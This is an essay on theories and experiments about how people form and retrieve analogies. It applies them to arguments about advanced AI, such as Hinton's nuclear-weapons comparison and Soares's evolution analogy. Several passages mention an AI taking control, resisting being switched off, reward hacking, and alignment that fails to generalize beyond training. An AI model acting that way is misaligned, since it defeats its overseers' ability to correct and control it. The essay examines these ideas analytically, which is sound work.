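# The cognitive science of analogy and what it implies for arguments about advanced AI

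## Three accounts of what an analogy is

An analogy is a comparison between two cases whose parts are related to one another in the same way, even if the cases look nothing alike. For example, a teacher might explain electric current by comparing it to water running through a pipe. People also use analogies to solve problems, form scientific hypotheses and persuade, and much of the public argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) consists of them. Three accounts of how people draw analogies have been especially influential. The psychologist Dedre Gentner published the first in 1983. The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard presented the second in *Mental Leaps* (1995), and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the psychologist Emmanuel Sander presented the third in *Surfaces and Essences* (2013).

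In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI systems, announced that he had left Google and warned that such systems might take control away from people. "It's like nuclear weapons," he told CNN. BigDATAwire's *AI Threat 'Like Nuclear Weapons,' Hinton Says* (2023) reports his argument that everybody would lose if AI took over, just as everybody loses in a nuclear war, so the United States and China should be able to reach an agreement. Two days later, in the PBS interview that Bennett and Cuevas published as *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, Hinton cited a precedent, saying that people had collaborated to make a global nuclear war less likely.

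Hinton claimed that a danger to every side gives every side a reason to cooperate, that this happened once with nuclear weapons, and that it can happen again with AI. Most of what people know about nuclear weapons, such as that they explode and are radioactive, is irrelevant to this argument.

Nuclear weapons are the *base* of his comparison, the familiar case he draws from; Holyoak and Thagard, in *The Analogical Mind* (1997), call it the source. AI is the *target*, the less familiar case he wants to clarify. Being radioactive is an *attribute*, a property of a single thing. Harming is a *first-order relation* because it holds between things, as when a war harms a country. A *higher-order relation* holds between relations. For example, the fact that a war would harm both countries causes them to seek an agreement. Here "causes" connects the relations of harming and seeking.

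Using an analogy takes several steps. In *retrieval*, a base comes to mind from long-term memory. In *mapping*, the person matches parts of the base to parts of the target, and may carry over to the target something so far known only of the base. This produces a *candidate inference*, in this case the claim that Washington and Beijing can agree. The inference may be false, so it needs *evaluation*. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the matches must be consistent with one another, the inference must not contradict what people already know about the target, and it should bear on the person's goal if they have one.

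Hinton later did some of this evaluation himself. In a 2025 podcast interview (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025), he pointed out that the atomic bomb was good for only one thing, whereas AI is useful in medicine, education and almost any industry with data. He concluded that nobody will stop AI's development. This blocks one inference a listener might have drawn from the same base, that governments would agree to stop building AI. It does not refute his 2023 argument, since governments could agree to prevent a takeover without agreeing to stop building.

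### Gentner: matching relations

One simple theory of similarity says that two things are more alike the more features they share and the fewer they do not. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, argued that this fails for analogy. Her example is that "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great as" matters. Similarly, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else, and the fact that both can be cylindrical does not strengthen the analogy.

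Gentner's theory starts from a description of each case as a set of statements. An attribute is a statement about one thing, such as LARGE(x), and a relation is a statement about two or more, such as COLLIDE(x, y). Write b₁ and b₂ for things in the base and t₁ and t₂ for their counterparts in the target. Her mapping rules are then:

1. Discard attributes. A(b₁) does not become A(t₁).
2. Try to keep relations. R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).
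3. In choosing which relations to keep, prefer those that a higher-order relation R′ binds into a system. R′[R₁(b₁, b₂), R₂(b₁, b₂)] becomes R′[R₁(t₁, t₂), R₂(t₁, t₂)].

She called the preference in rule 3 *systematicity*. Her main example is the analogy between the atom and the solar system, associated with the physicist Ernest Rutherford. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron.

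| Statement about the solar system | Kind | What happens to it in the atom |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | Attribute | Dropped |
| The sun is massive | Attribute | Dropped |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | First-order relation, isolated | Dropped |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | First-order relation, part of the system | The nucleus is more massive than the electron |
| The sun attracts the planet | First-order relation, part of the system | The nucleus attracts the electron |
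| The planet revolves around the sun | First-order relation, part of the system | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| The attraction causes the revolving | Higher-order relation | The attraction causes the revolving |

The puzzle in this table is why "more massive than" survives and "hotter than" does not. Both are relations, and they have exactly the same form. The difference lies in what else depends on them. Let M and m be the masses of the sun and the planet, A and a their accelerations, R the distance between them and G the gravitational constant. Then the force is

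F = GMm/R² = ma = MA.

The sun and a planet pull on each other with equal force, so the lighter planet accelerates more, which is why it revolves around the sun. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. If the attraction weakened, the distance between them would grow. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution constrain one another, while temperature does not appear in the gravitational equation. The same dependencies hold for the atom, where F = kQq/R² = ma = MA, with Q and q as the sizes of the two electric charges and k as a constant. Gentner thought people don't need the equations, only a vague recognition that force, mass and motion are related.

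Gentner deliberately based Rule 3 only on the form of the statements. A listener who hears "heat is like water" might know that a vessel contains water and has a lid, and also that puncturing the vessel causes the water to flow out. The listener should prefer the fact about puncturing, which helps explain how a warm house loses heat in winter. Gentner chose not to get this result by stipulating that people look for causes, which she thought too narrow, or for whatever is appropriate, which she thought too vague. Causal knowledge usually has the more deeply nested structure, so a preference for nested structure selects it anyway. She and her colleagues later built these principles into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine.

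A rule based only on form cannot distinguish true inferences from false ones. Gentner accepted this and treated the plausibility of the inferences as a separate matter. Her own example compares the atom to the solar system. The mapping is as good as it ever was, but physicists have rejected one of its conclusions, that electrons travel round the nucleus in planetary orbits.

Gentner also used the distinction between attributes and relations to sort comparisons. When both match, as between our solar system and another star with planets, the comparison is a *literal similarity*. When relations match but most attributes do not, as between the solar system and the atom, it is an analogy. When only attributes match, as when a sunflower looks like the sun, it is *mere appearance*, which she considered sometimes appealing but of very little use for explanation. Literal similarity gradually becomes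 analogy as fewer attributes match. Comparing a chatbot with its successor is close to literal similarity, while Hinton's comparison is much closer to analogy. More broadly, *surface similarity* is likeness in the things, people and settings involved, and *structural similarity* is likeness in the system of relations, above all causal ones, whatever the things involved.

Gentner had some evidence that people focus on relations. She asked participants to write out their interpretations of comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", and judges who did not know the theory classed each statement as an attribute or a relation. Relations outnumbered attributes, but not when the same participants simply described objects. Participants also gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most relational material. This supports the first two rules fairly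 directly. It is weaker evidence for systematicity, because it does not show that people pass over an isolated relation in favour of a connected one.

### Holyoak and Thagard: similarity, structure and purpose

In Gentner's theory, a person's reasons for making a comparison play no part in the matching, but in Holyoak and Thagard's they do. Holyoak and Thagard describe three pressures that act together: similarity between the elements, consistent structure, and the purpose of the person making the analogy. None of these is a strict rule, and they compare them to the competing demands on an architect, who has to find a design that satisfies all of them reasonably well.

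Their first example is Aaron, a two-year-old whose mother used to kiss his injuries better. One morning she said that her own hand hurt, and he offered to kiss it. Similarity alone would have matched his mother with herself, so he would have told her to kiss her own hand. Structure matched her with him, since she was now the injured one. Purpose explains why he thought of past injuries rather than past mornings when she had dressed him.

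The relative importance of similarity, structure and purpose changes from step to step, as Hitchcock explains in a review of *Mental Leaps*. Similarity matters most when a person selects a base, though this claim rests on laboratory experiments that Hofstadter and Sander reject as unlike ordinary life. Structure matters most in the mapping. Purpose matters most in the evaluation, because a good analogy is one that does what the person needed it to do. Holyoak and Thagard add a final step, learning, in which the person keeps the pattern common to both cases for later use.

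Holyoak and Barbara Spellman conducted a study that shows the tension between similarity and structure. During the first two days of the American-led counterattack against Iraq in January 1991, they asked students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler, and then to name the Second World War counterparts of the other parties. The United States could correspond to itself, because it is the same country, or to Great Britain, because both led the early opposition to an aggressor. Most students who knew the history gave one of two coherent answers, matching either the United States with itself and President Bush with Roosevelt, or the United States with Britain and Bush with Churchill. In a second study, students first read a short, accurate history of the war that was slanted towards one leader and country, and the slant moved them from one answer to the other. Even when the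 history made Churchill the chief leader and America the chief country, students tended to give one of the two coherent answers.

"Analogical Mapping by Constraint Satisfaction" describes a computer program, ACME, that reproduces this pattern. ACME creates a unit for each possible match, such as Iraq with Germany or Kuwait with Austria. Matches that fit together excite one another. For example, if Iraq corresponds to Germany and "invade" to "occupy", then Kuwait probably corresponds to Austria. Rival matches for the same element inhibit one another. Two further units supply extra activation, one to matches between similar concepts and the other to matches that serve the analogy's purpose. All the other units start close to zero. Activation spreads through the network over many small updates, and the matches still active when the network settles form the mapping.

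Spellman and Holyoak used two soap operas to test whether purpose changes a mapping. In one, a professor named Peter is the boss of his assistant, Mary, and is in love with her. The other has two bosses and two subordinates, and the subordinates pursue the bosses. Peter therefore resembles the bosses in his job and the subordinates in his romantic life. Students wrote the next episode of the second soap opera, modeling it either on an episode in which Peter tried to steal credit for Mary's ideas or on one in which he tried to seduce her. Most gave Peter's part to a character who matched him on the relation their episode required, whether work or romance. When the students afterwards paired up the characters, they showed the same preference, but more weakly.

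Holyoak and Thagard take this as evidence that purpose affects the mapping process itself. It is decent evidence that goals change the mappings people end up with, but a defender of Gentner could reply that the assignment changed which relations the students were thinking about. A purely structural matching procedure could then have produced different answers because it started from different relations. The weaker effect in the second task is compatible with either reading.

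### Hofstadter and Sander: categories as analogies

Hofstadter and Sander hold that thinking consists of analogy, whereas Gentner, Holyoak and Thagard treat analogy as one kind of thinking among others. In a passage quoted in The Brooklyn Rail's review of *Surfaces and Essences*, Hofstadter and Sander describe analogy as drawing selectively on what one has been through before in order to understand something new in another domain. They hold that categorizing something already meets this definition. Someone who sees a dog, for example, assumes it has a heart and lungs and might bite, though none of this is visible. The person carries these assumptions over from earlier dogs, much as Hinton carried over an agreement from the Cold War.

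On this view a category is more like a growing family of comparisons than a labelled box. Ball (2013) begins a review of Hofstadter and Sander's *Surfaces and Essences* with comparisons that most people no longer notice: a file was once a sheaf of papers, a folder a cardboard sleeve and a desktop a piece of wood. Each word spread to computers because somebody saw the new thing as playing the role of the old one. According to Kirkus Reviews' notice of the book, Hofstadter and Sander think that every concept grows this way, through a long series of mostly unconscious analogies. If so, calling an AI system a "tool" or an "agent" is as much an analogy as calling it a bomb, though a less conspicuous one. The same would be true of a forecaster's *reference class*, a set of past cases whose outcomes the forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case.

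The usual complaint about *Surfaces and Essences* is that a notion covering all of thought may explain little of it. A reviewer for the New York Journal of Books found examples in the book but no theory, and called its main claim "perhaps even a tautology". Cohen (2013), in Times Higher Education, admired the book's insight but thought that it answered fewer questions than Hofstadter and Sander imagined. Hofstadter and Sander defend the claim in a dialogue between two characters, Katy and Anna, part of which appears in The Irish Times' review. Katy offers an example to show that analogy is subjective, and Anna uses the same example to show that categorization is subjective too. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that categorizing is objective and analogy is not. But it does not really meet the complaint, because if good and bad thinking are both analogy, the difference between them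 still needs explaining.

Hofstadter had offered a mechanism much earlier, in Copycat, a program he developed with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in the 1980s. Copycat solves puzzles about strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people describe the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" and answer ijl. That description fails for xyz, because z has no successor in Copycat's alphabet, which does not wrap round to a.

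One way out is to describe the change more literally, as "replace the rightmost letter by d", which gives xyd. A more elegant way is to match a, the first letter of the alphabet, with z, the last. The two strings are then mirror images, since abc runs forward through the alphabet from left to right, starting at a, and xyz runs backward from right to left, starting at z. "Rightmost" now corresponds to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor", so the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which changes x to w and gives wyz. Copycat reaches xyd far more often than wyz, but its internal measure of how well everything fits together gives wyz a better score.

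In this solution, the description of xyz changes partway through. At first, z is described only as the rightmost letter. Copycat adds that z is the last letter of the alphabet only because its first attempt at a match fails. Psychologists call the way a person first represents a situation, whether concretely or under an abstract category, its *encoding*. Copycat encodes and maps at the same time. Burns (1995), reviewing Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, identifies this constant interaction between representing and processing information as a recurring theme of the book. Burns also mentions a possible criticism, that the designer writes in advance the small pieces of code that do the processing. Copycat can come to describe z as the last letter only because Hofstadter and Mitchell gave it the concept "last".

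### Where the accounts part

In all three accounts, an analogy is more than a tally of shared features, and its matches must be consistent. For example, if Bush is Churchill, then America should be Britain, and if a corresponds to z, then right should correspond to left. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whose entry leans heavily on Gentner's work, reports considerable convergence in the field on points like these. Two disagreements remain that matter for judging a comparison such as Hinton's.

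The accounts differ on the role of purpose. Hinton wanted governments to cooperate, and he used the part of nuclear history about cooperation. A speaker who wanted to restrict the sale of AI chips could use the same history and match chips to enriched uranium. On Gentner's account, both speakers map by the same structural rules, and purpose has its effect before the mapping, when the speaker decides what to describe, or afterwards, when someone judges the result. Holyoak and Thagard think purpose also influences the matching itself. If they are right, two people with the same facts could arrive at different counterparts because they want different things from the comparison.

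The other disagreement is about how the cases come to be described. Gentner's rules take as input a representation of how a person construes each case, and they don't explain how the person arrived at it. ACME likewise needs somebody to supply the two sets of statements. Hofstadter thinks that forming these descriptions is much of what making an analogy involves. Once Hinton has described an AI takeover as an event in which every country loses, nuclear war is an obvious match and the mapping is nearly finished. Somebody who described advanced AI as a prize that one country will win would start from different statements and probably choose a different base. Checking Hinton's analogy relation by relation would show whether the match holds under his description, but not whether "everybody loses" was the right description.

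## How comparisons come to mind, and when surface resemblance misleads

People often fail to think of a useful case even when they know it well. The standard demonstration uses a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumor that surgeons cannot remove. A ray strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weaker ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

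Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak used this radiation problem in studies published in 1980 and 1983. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) reports that only about 10% of people normally find the solution. Among participants who had first read a story about soldiers converging on a fort, about 30% did. When the experimenters hinted that the story might be relevant, about 75% did, though *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) puts this last figure at 80 to 90%. The main difficulty was therefore retrieval, since most participants remembered the story well enough to use it but didn't think to do so without a hint.

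The general divides his army to protect his own troops, whereas the doctor divides the ray to protect the surrounding tissue. The psychologist Mark Keane corrected this mismatch and got much the same result. He also found that participants thought of a story about a surgeon far more often than the one about the general, although they could apply either story equally well once they had it in front of them.

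### The 1993 story experiments

Gentner and her colleagues studied which kinds of similarity bring a case to mind. In their first experiment, 30 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read 32 short stories, 14 of which were fillers. One of the other 18 was about Karla, an old hawk. A hunter shoots at her with featherless arrows and misses. Karla realizes he wants her feathers and offers him a few, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

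About a week later the students read 18 new stories, one for each original, and wrote down any original that came to mind. Each new story repeated the main events of its original in different words, so every pair shared first-order relations. The new stories were of three kinds, which differed in what else they shared with the originals, and each student read six of each. Afterwards the students rated each pair for soundness, meaning how well someone could predict the new story from the original.

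| New story | What it shares with Karla's story | Originals recalled | Soundness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface match: an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise of safety, and he later kills her with an arrow that carries them | Characters and events | 78% | 2.80 |
| Analogy: a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, offers to sell the attacker its computers, and receives a promise of peace | Events and causal plot | 44% | 4.40 |
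| Events only: a country sells its neighbor a computer in return for a promise of peace, and the neighbor later attacks with missiles that the computer guides | Events | 25% | 2.74 |

The students were most often reminded of an original by the stories they considered poor matches for it. Across all the pairs, soundness had almost no correlation with recall. The pattern was weaker for the detail that ended each original and had no counterpart in the new stories (in Karla's story, the hunter goes off and shoots deer). Students remembered these details only slightly more often after surface matches than after analogies.

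The instructions had also warned the students against superficial resemblances, which might explain why they rated surface matches so low. In a second experiment, Gentner and colleagues removed the warning and had other people do the rating. Analogies still scored much higher for soundness, and the gap in recall widened, with 53% for surface matches and 12% for analogies. Recall was 56% for stories that matched in characters, events and plot, so adding the right plot to a surface match hardly improved recall. In a third experiment, even stories that shared only the kinds of characters and things involved led to more recall than analogies did, 17% compared with 7%. In a fourth, students given a recognition test could tell the matches apart by their relations, so they had not simply forgotten the plots.

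Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh used versions of the radiation problem and found that surface and structural similarity had about equal influence on whether people thought of the earlier story. Other studies from this period found that surface similarity dominated.

### A quick search and a careful comparison

The 1993 results are puzzling because people are sensitive to structure when they compare two cases in front of them and much less so when they search their memories, yet distant analogies occasionally occur to them. Forbus and colleagues built a computer model, MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), to explain this. Their idea is that comparing the full structure of a new situation with everything in memory would take too much computation, so a quick search first picks out a few candidates.

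The quick search reduces each case to a list of numbers, recording how much of each kind of element it contains. It ignores how the elements fit together. If pᵢ is the amount of element i in the new situation and mᵢ the amount in a remembered case, the score is

p · m = Σ pᵢmᵢ.

Suppose that the new situation is "a hunter attacks a hawk, which causes the hawk to give him feathers", and that memory contains two cases:

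- A hawk gives a hunter feathers, which causes him to attack the hawk.
- A country attacks its neighbor, which causes the neighbor to give it computers.

Counting each element once, the other hawk case shares six elements with the new situation (hunter, hawk, feathers, attack, give and cause), so it scores 6. The case of the two countries shares only attack, give and cause, so it scores 3, even though it has the right causal structure and the other hawk case has it backwards. The real model uses richer descriptions, but its score also ignores how the elements are connected.

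The model then passes the few best candidates to the Structure-Mapping Engine, which compares them with the new situation relation by relation. If the case of the two countries is among them, it will easily be the best match. But if memory holds many stories about hawks and hunters, those may fill the list instead, and the person is left with a reminder that looks poor on inspection. This matches how the students rated their own reminders. Forbus and colleagues designed MAC/FAC to explain that pattern, though, so reproducing it is only modest evidence for the model.

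The quick search is often useful, because in ordinary life things that look alike often work alike. Minervino and Trench (2022), in *Structural vs. Superficial Similarity During Unprompted Analogical Retrieval*, give the example of pandemics. Two situations that both involve viruses, hospitals and vaccines probably also share the structure of a pandemic, and an earlier pandemic is a better guide to a new one than a war is.

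### When a bad case comes to mind

Recalling a bad case and relying on it can leave people worse off than if they had never known it, whereas failing to recall a good one does not. In a 1984 study, Brian Ross taught people six principles of probability, each through a problem with its own story line, such as a drunk and his keys. He then gave them new problems with story lines that resembled the one used to teach the right principle, resembled one used to teach a wrong principle, or were unrelated. As Gentner and colleagues summarize the results, people did better than with unrelated story lines when the story line resembled the right principle's, and worse when it resembled a wrong principle's. Ross later found that the story line strongly affected which earlier problem people thought of, but had little effect on whether they applied its principle correctly.

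Thomas Gilovich reported a similar effect on political judgments in 1981. He asked students how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy. One version hinted at the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Another hinted at Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during much of that war. These details had no bearing on the right policy, but students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention. They did not rate the crisis as more similar to that war, though. This is more worrying than the 1993 result, where students recognized a poor match when asked to judge it, because people may not examine a comparison that they don't know is influencing them.

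### The dispute over laboratory tasks

Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar challenged the laboratory findings in 2000. *Bridging the "retrieval gap"* (Raynal, Clément and colleagues, 2026) describes how Blanchette and Dunbar asked participants to imagine that a non-profit organization had hired them to persuade citizens and the government that a political strategy was justified or flawed. Participants could use any analogies they liked, and most of those they produced came from outside politics and economics. People apparently had little trouble finding distant analogies when they could draw on their own knowledge for a purpose.

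Hofstadter and Sander, who hold that analogy is the basis of all thinking, made a related criticism in 2013. Participants in the laboratory read as many as 32 inconsequential stories in a row, whereas people in everyday life draw on events that once had their full attention and that they have often recalled since. That attention and recall probably give them a more general grasp of what happened. On this view, the experiments are better evidence of how people remember dull stories than of how they use experience.

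Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino saw two problems with Blanchette and Dunbar's evidence. Participants might have invented their analogies instead of remembering them, and they might have known more distant cases than close ones. For *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval* (2014), they therefore used popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that participants had already seen. Participants faced a situation with the same structure as part of a film and had to argue for a position by analogy. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 70% used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, and 30% when it did not. This shows that surface similarity helps people recall even familiar material. The structure matched in both conditions, so the result doesn't show that surface similarity matters more than structural similarity.

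Lucas Raynal, Evelyne Clément and Sander tested the two kinds of similarity directly against each other. They also pointed out a flaw in the Karla stories. In the surface match, as in the original story, a bird gives a hunter feathers in return for a promise of safety, and the plots diverge only at the end. Shared structure may therefore explain some of the surface matches' success in the 1993 study.

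*Challenging the superficial similarities superiority account for analogical retrieval* (Raynal, Clément and Sander, 2017) used new stories to avoid this. In one, a pizza seller gives a rival his dough recipe, and the grateful rival moves his truck elsewhere. Participants had earlier read a story that matched it in structure, about a girl who gives a romantic rival fashion advice, and one that matched it on the surface, about two pizza sellers who dress up as Italians in one market and as Germans in another. About 85% of the relevant stories that participants recalled matched in structure, and 15% matched on the surface. Three more experiments in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?* (Raynal, Clément and Sander, 2020) also reversed the 1993 result.

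Trench, Minervino and their colleagues replied that the story about Italian and German costumes was too weak a competitor, since it shared pizza sellers with the new story but none of its events. In *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches* (Trench, Tavernini and colleagues, 2020), one new story is about a tennis player who boasts about his girlfriend until an irritated friend takes her from him. The analogous story is about a scientist who boasts about a theory until a student steals it. One surface match contains a sportsman, a beautiful woman, a party and boasting, but the boasting comes after he has lost her. Another contains only similar people and things. Each participant read the analogous stories along with one type of surface match. A second experiment used more distant analogies, such as a story about a family who enjoy their luxurious playground in full view of poorer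 neighbors, who then use it while the family is away.

| Surface match shared | Analogy | Surface match recalled | Analogy recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things and events | Closer | 96% | 53% |
| Things and events | More distant | 97% | 28% |
| Things only | Closer | 59% | 76% |
| Things only | More distant | 72% | 71% |

Neither difference in the last two rows is statistically significant. In the last column, participants recalled the same analogies much less often when they also had a strong surface match in memory. Trench and colleagues concluded that human retrieval is less limited than the 1993 results suggested, but less sophisticated than Raynal's group claimed.

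Another objection was that Raynal's participants had read so few stories that they could run through them one by one. To avoid this, Minervino and Trench went back to films. Their participants read a story in which geologists artificially reproduce earthquakes in the Arizona desert. An official warns that such phenomena can escape human control. The containment fails while he is inspecting the site in a helicopter flown by a rescue firefighter, and he cancels the project. The plot is roughly that of *Jurassic Park*, with earthquakes in place of dinosaurs. The earthquakes, helicopter and firefighter come from *San Andreas*, a disaster film with an unrelated plot. Of the 50 participants who passed a quiz on both films, 52% had thought of *San Andreas* while reading and 14% of *Jurassic Park*. In a second experiment, which used well-known Argentine news events, the figures were 38.5% for the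 surface match and 5.8% for the structural one.

Raynal, Clément and Sander (2024), in *The role of surface and structural similarities*, responded with an experiment using short video clips of everyday scenes. In one clip, a guest at a birthday party hands someone else the slice of cake with a hair on it so as to get the last clean one. The clip reminded viewers of a clip with the same kind of trick more often than of another birthday. The result held when the researchers added more unrelated clips. To explain the Argentine results, they argued that reproducing dangerous natural phenomena is an unfamiliar idea and that the surface matches in the news experiment still shared some structure.

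### How encoding and expertise might reconcile the results

In 2025, Raynal and Sander turned this line of argument into a general model called ADAPTER ("As Deep As Possible Target Encoding and Retrieval"). Neuroscience News' *Memory Chooses Meaning Over Surface Similarities* reports that they based it on about a hundred studies. According to the model, people encode a situation as abstractly as their existing categories allow. Suppose a friend declines a dinner invitation by claiming to have another appointment. Someone who encodes this as "making up an excuse" may remember using a sore knee to get out of sports training. Someone without a suitable category will rely on surface similarity and remember an earlier dinner at the same restaurant.

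This fits much of the evidence. Hardly anyone has a ready category for weak forces converging on a target, but nearly everyone knows about winning over a rival with kindness. It also fits the finding, reported in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that people get better at retrieving purely structural matches as they gain expertise, perhaps because a field's technical terms give them names for relations. "Positive feedback loop", for example, covers both melting ice that speeds up warming and a microphone that howls next to its speaker. Surface resemblance still influences experts, however. Laura Novick found that expert mathematicians, like novices, often first thought of problems that were only superficially similar, but rejected them more quickly.

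Other people can acquire some of this ability without years of training. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) argue in *Reviving inert knowledge* that comparing two analogous cases helps people extract their common structure, which then helps them recall earlier events that share it.

ADAPTER's weakness is that familiarity can be used to explain any result. When people fail to recall a structural match, a defender of the model can say the category was unfamiliar. The news experiment is hard to explain this way because its structure, in which authorities break their own rules, seems very familiar. Raynal and colleagues accept that it is familiar, but attribute the result to structure hidden in the surface match. They may be right, but for a convincing test, researchers would need to measure both the familiarity of the category and the overlap in structure before seeing what people recall.

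Recent experiments have studied what psychologists call *schema-governed* categories, whose members share a pattern of roles and relations, as robberies do, whatever the things involved. Valeria Olguín and colleagues found that reading about a bicycle theft was more likely to remind people of a stolen vehicle than of a stolen electronic password, although all three are thefts. Raynal and colleagues object that the vehicle theft resembles the bicycle theft in both the kind of thing stolen and the pattern of relations, so the result can't show which similarity prompted the reminding.

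In their own 2026 study, participants read brief anecdotes and reported any memories that came to mind. When an anecdote combined a category with a typical setting, such as making up an excuse not to go out with someone, memories that matched in both respects were the most common. When the setting was unusual, such as an excuse not to visit an art exhibition, memories that matched only in structure outnumbered those that matched only on the surface. This is good evidence that familiar categories can guide retrieval. But people may have more memories of excuses than of art exhibitions, a problem much like the one Trench and Minervino saw in Blanchette and Dunbar's work.

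A compromise may be emerging. *Retrieval of Analogous Events Belonging to the Same Schema-Governed Category* reports that people mostly recall events from the same category, especially those that are similar on the dimensions that matter for that category. Categories also affect which comparisons people accept. In *Analogical Relatedness Between Exemplars of Schema-Governed Categories*, Minervino, Rodriguez Osztreicher and Trench (2025) asked 80 people to rate pairs of events from 1 (not analogous) to 5 (very analogous). Pairs that shared only a category averaged 3.64. An example is buying a passport and altering one, which are both crimes but otherwise have little in common as actions. Pairs that shared only a similar relation averaged 2.52.

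### Which comparisons with AI come first to mind

These findings suggest that people who know little about AI will often compare it to things it resembles on the surface. Descriptions of AI systems mention computers, programs, robots and machines that talk. These details should remind people of film robots and familiar software more readily than of, say, a company whose sales staff met their targets by cheating customers, even if the company is the better guide to how a system trained to achieve high scores might behave.

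How much this matters depends on the question. Older software is probably a reasonable guide to whether a new chatbot will have bugs, but it is a poor guide to whether an AI system might resist being switched off, since a word processor has no goals that switching it off would frustrate. A film robot may talk much like a real system, but a screenwriter invented its motives.

Expertise should help here too. AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for a system that gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and someone who knows the term may well think of the sales staff. But a familiar category can also mislead. Someone who thinks of competition between AI companies as an arms race will tend to remember other arms races, whether or not the description is right. Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons shows that people can compare AI with things from distant fields, though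 his comparison also depends on the description he started from. Deliberately listing several cases may offer some protection against both problems.

This application to AI is an inference, because none of the experiments described here used advanced AI as the target. The closest one used *Jurassic Park*, in which people create something powerful, ignore warnings and lose control of it. Many warnings about AI have the same plot. Only 14% of the participants who knew both films thought of *Jurassic Park*. The popularity of film robots in public debate cannot settle the matter either, since someone who mentions *The Terminator* may be repeating a headline. A direct test could describe an AI accident that resembles one well-known film in its setting and another in its plot, and ask people who have seen both which one came to mind.

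## Checking a comparison part by part

Once a comparison comes to mind, a person can check it relation by relation. The comparison between AI training and human evolution is a good one to practice on, because people on both sides of the debate about AI risk have examined it closely. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares used it to argue that an AI system's good behavior may not survive a large jump in its abilities.

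Natural selection favored apes with higher inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those that passed on more copies of their genes, including copies carried by relatives. The apes never aimed at fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and these drives raised their fitness in the environment where they lived. Their human descendants became intelligent enough to understand fitness and pursue it deliberately, but they invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children. Soares expects a similar result in AI, where "capabilities generalize further than alignment". He thinks some system will become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, far outside its training, and that its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers want, will then turn out to have been shallow.

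### From local matches to a mapping

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), the program built on Gentner's theory, compares two cases in three stages. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate the stages by comparing water flow with heat flow. Water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher. The beaker is also wider than the vial. In the target case, heat flows along a metal bar from warm coffee to an ice cube, and the coffee is hotter than the ice.

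1. SME matches every relation in the base with every identical relation in the target, even if the matches conflict. "Higher pressure" and "wider" both match "hotter", because each is a case of one quantity being greater than another.
2. SME gathers the matches into clusters that obey two rules. Each element may have only one counterpart, and if two relations match, the things they relate must match in the same roles. Given "Fido chased Fluffy" and "Fluffy chased Squeaky", Fido corresponds to Fluffy and Fluffy to Squeaky, even though Fluffy appears in both sentences. SME then scores the clusters and favors those with deeper structure, which is Gentner's systematicity. The cluster containing pressure wins.
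3. SME merges clusters that are compatible, starting with the best. It then carries over whatever belongs to the shared system in the base but is missing from the target. Here the candidate inference is that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.

We can work through the same steps by hand for the comparison between evolution and AI development. In the first stage, natural selection matches both training, which keeps changes to a neural network that raise its score, and the researchers' search for good designs, which keeps the ones that work well. In the second stage, these matches fall into separate clusters. If natural selection corresponds to training, as Soares has it, then human drives correspond to the dispositions that the AI learns. If natural selection corresponds to the researchers' search, then the genome corresponds to the computer code, and what a person learns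 in a lifetime corresponds to what the AI learns in training. Under the one-counterpart rule, a comparison can't use both clusters at once.

| Human evolution | AI training | Kind of relation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection favors apes with higher fitness | Training favors changes that raise the score | First-order | Match |
| This **causes** apes to have drives that raise fitness where they live | This **causes** the AI to have dispositions that score well in training | Causal | Match, but disputed |
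| Humans become far more capable than their ancestors | The AI becomes far more capable than earlier systems | First-order | Forecast |
| New abilities **cause** humans to have options, such as condoms, that separate the drives from fitness | New abilities **cause** the AI to have options that separate its dispositions from what its developers want | Causal | Candidate inference |
| Humans follow the drives anyway, which **causes** their behavior to stop serving fitness | The AI follows its dispositions anyway, which **causes** its good behavior to fail to generalize | Causal | Candidate inference |

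Fitness corresponds to the training score in the first row and to the developers' wishes in the fourth. That is consistent only if the score measures exactly what the developers want, and often it doesn't. This problem is easy to miss when the comparison is made in prose instead of written out row by row.

### Which inferences people draw

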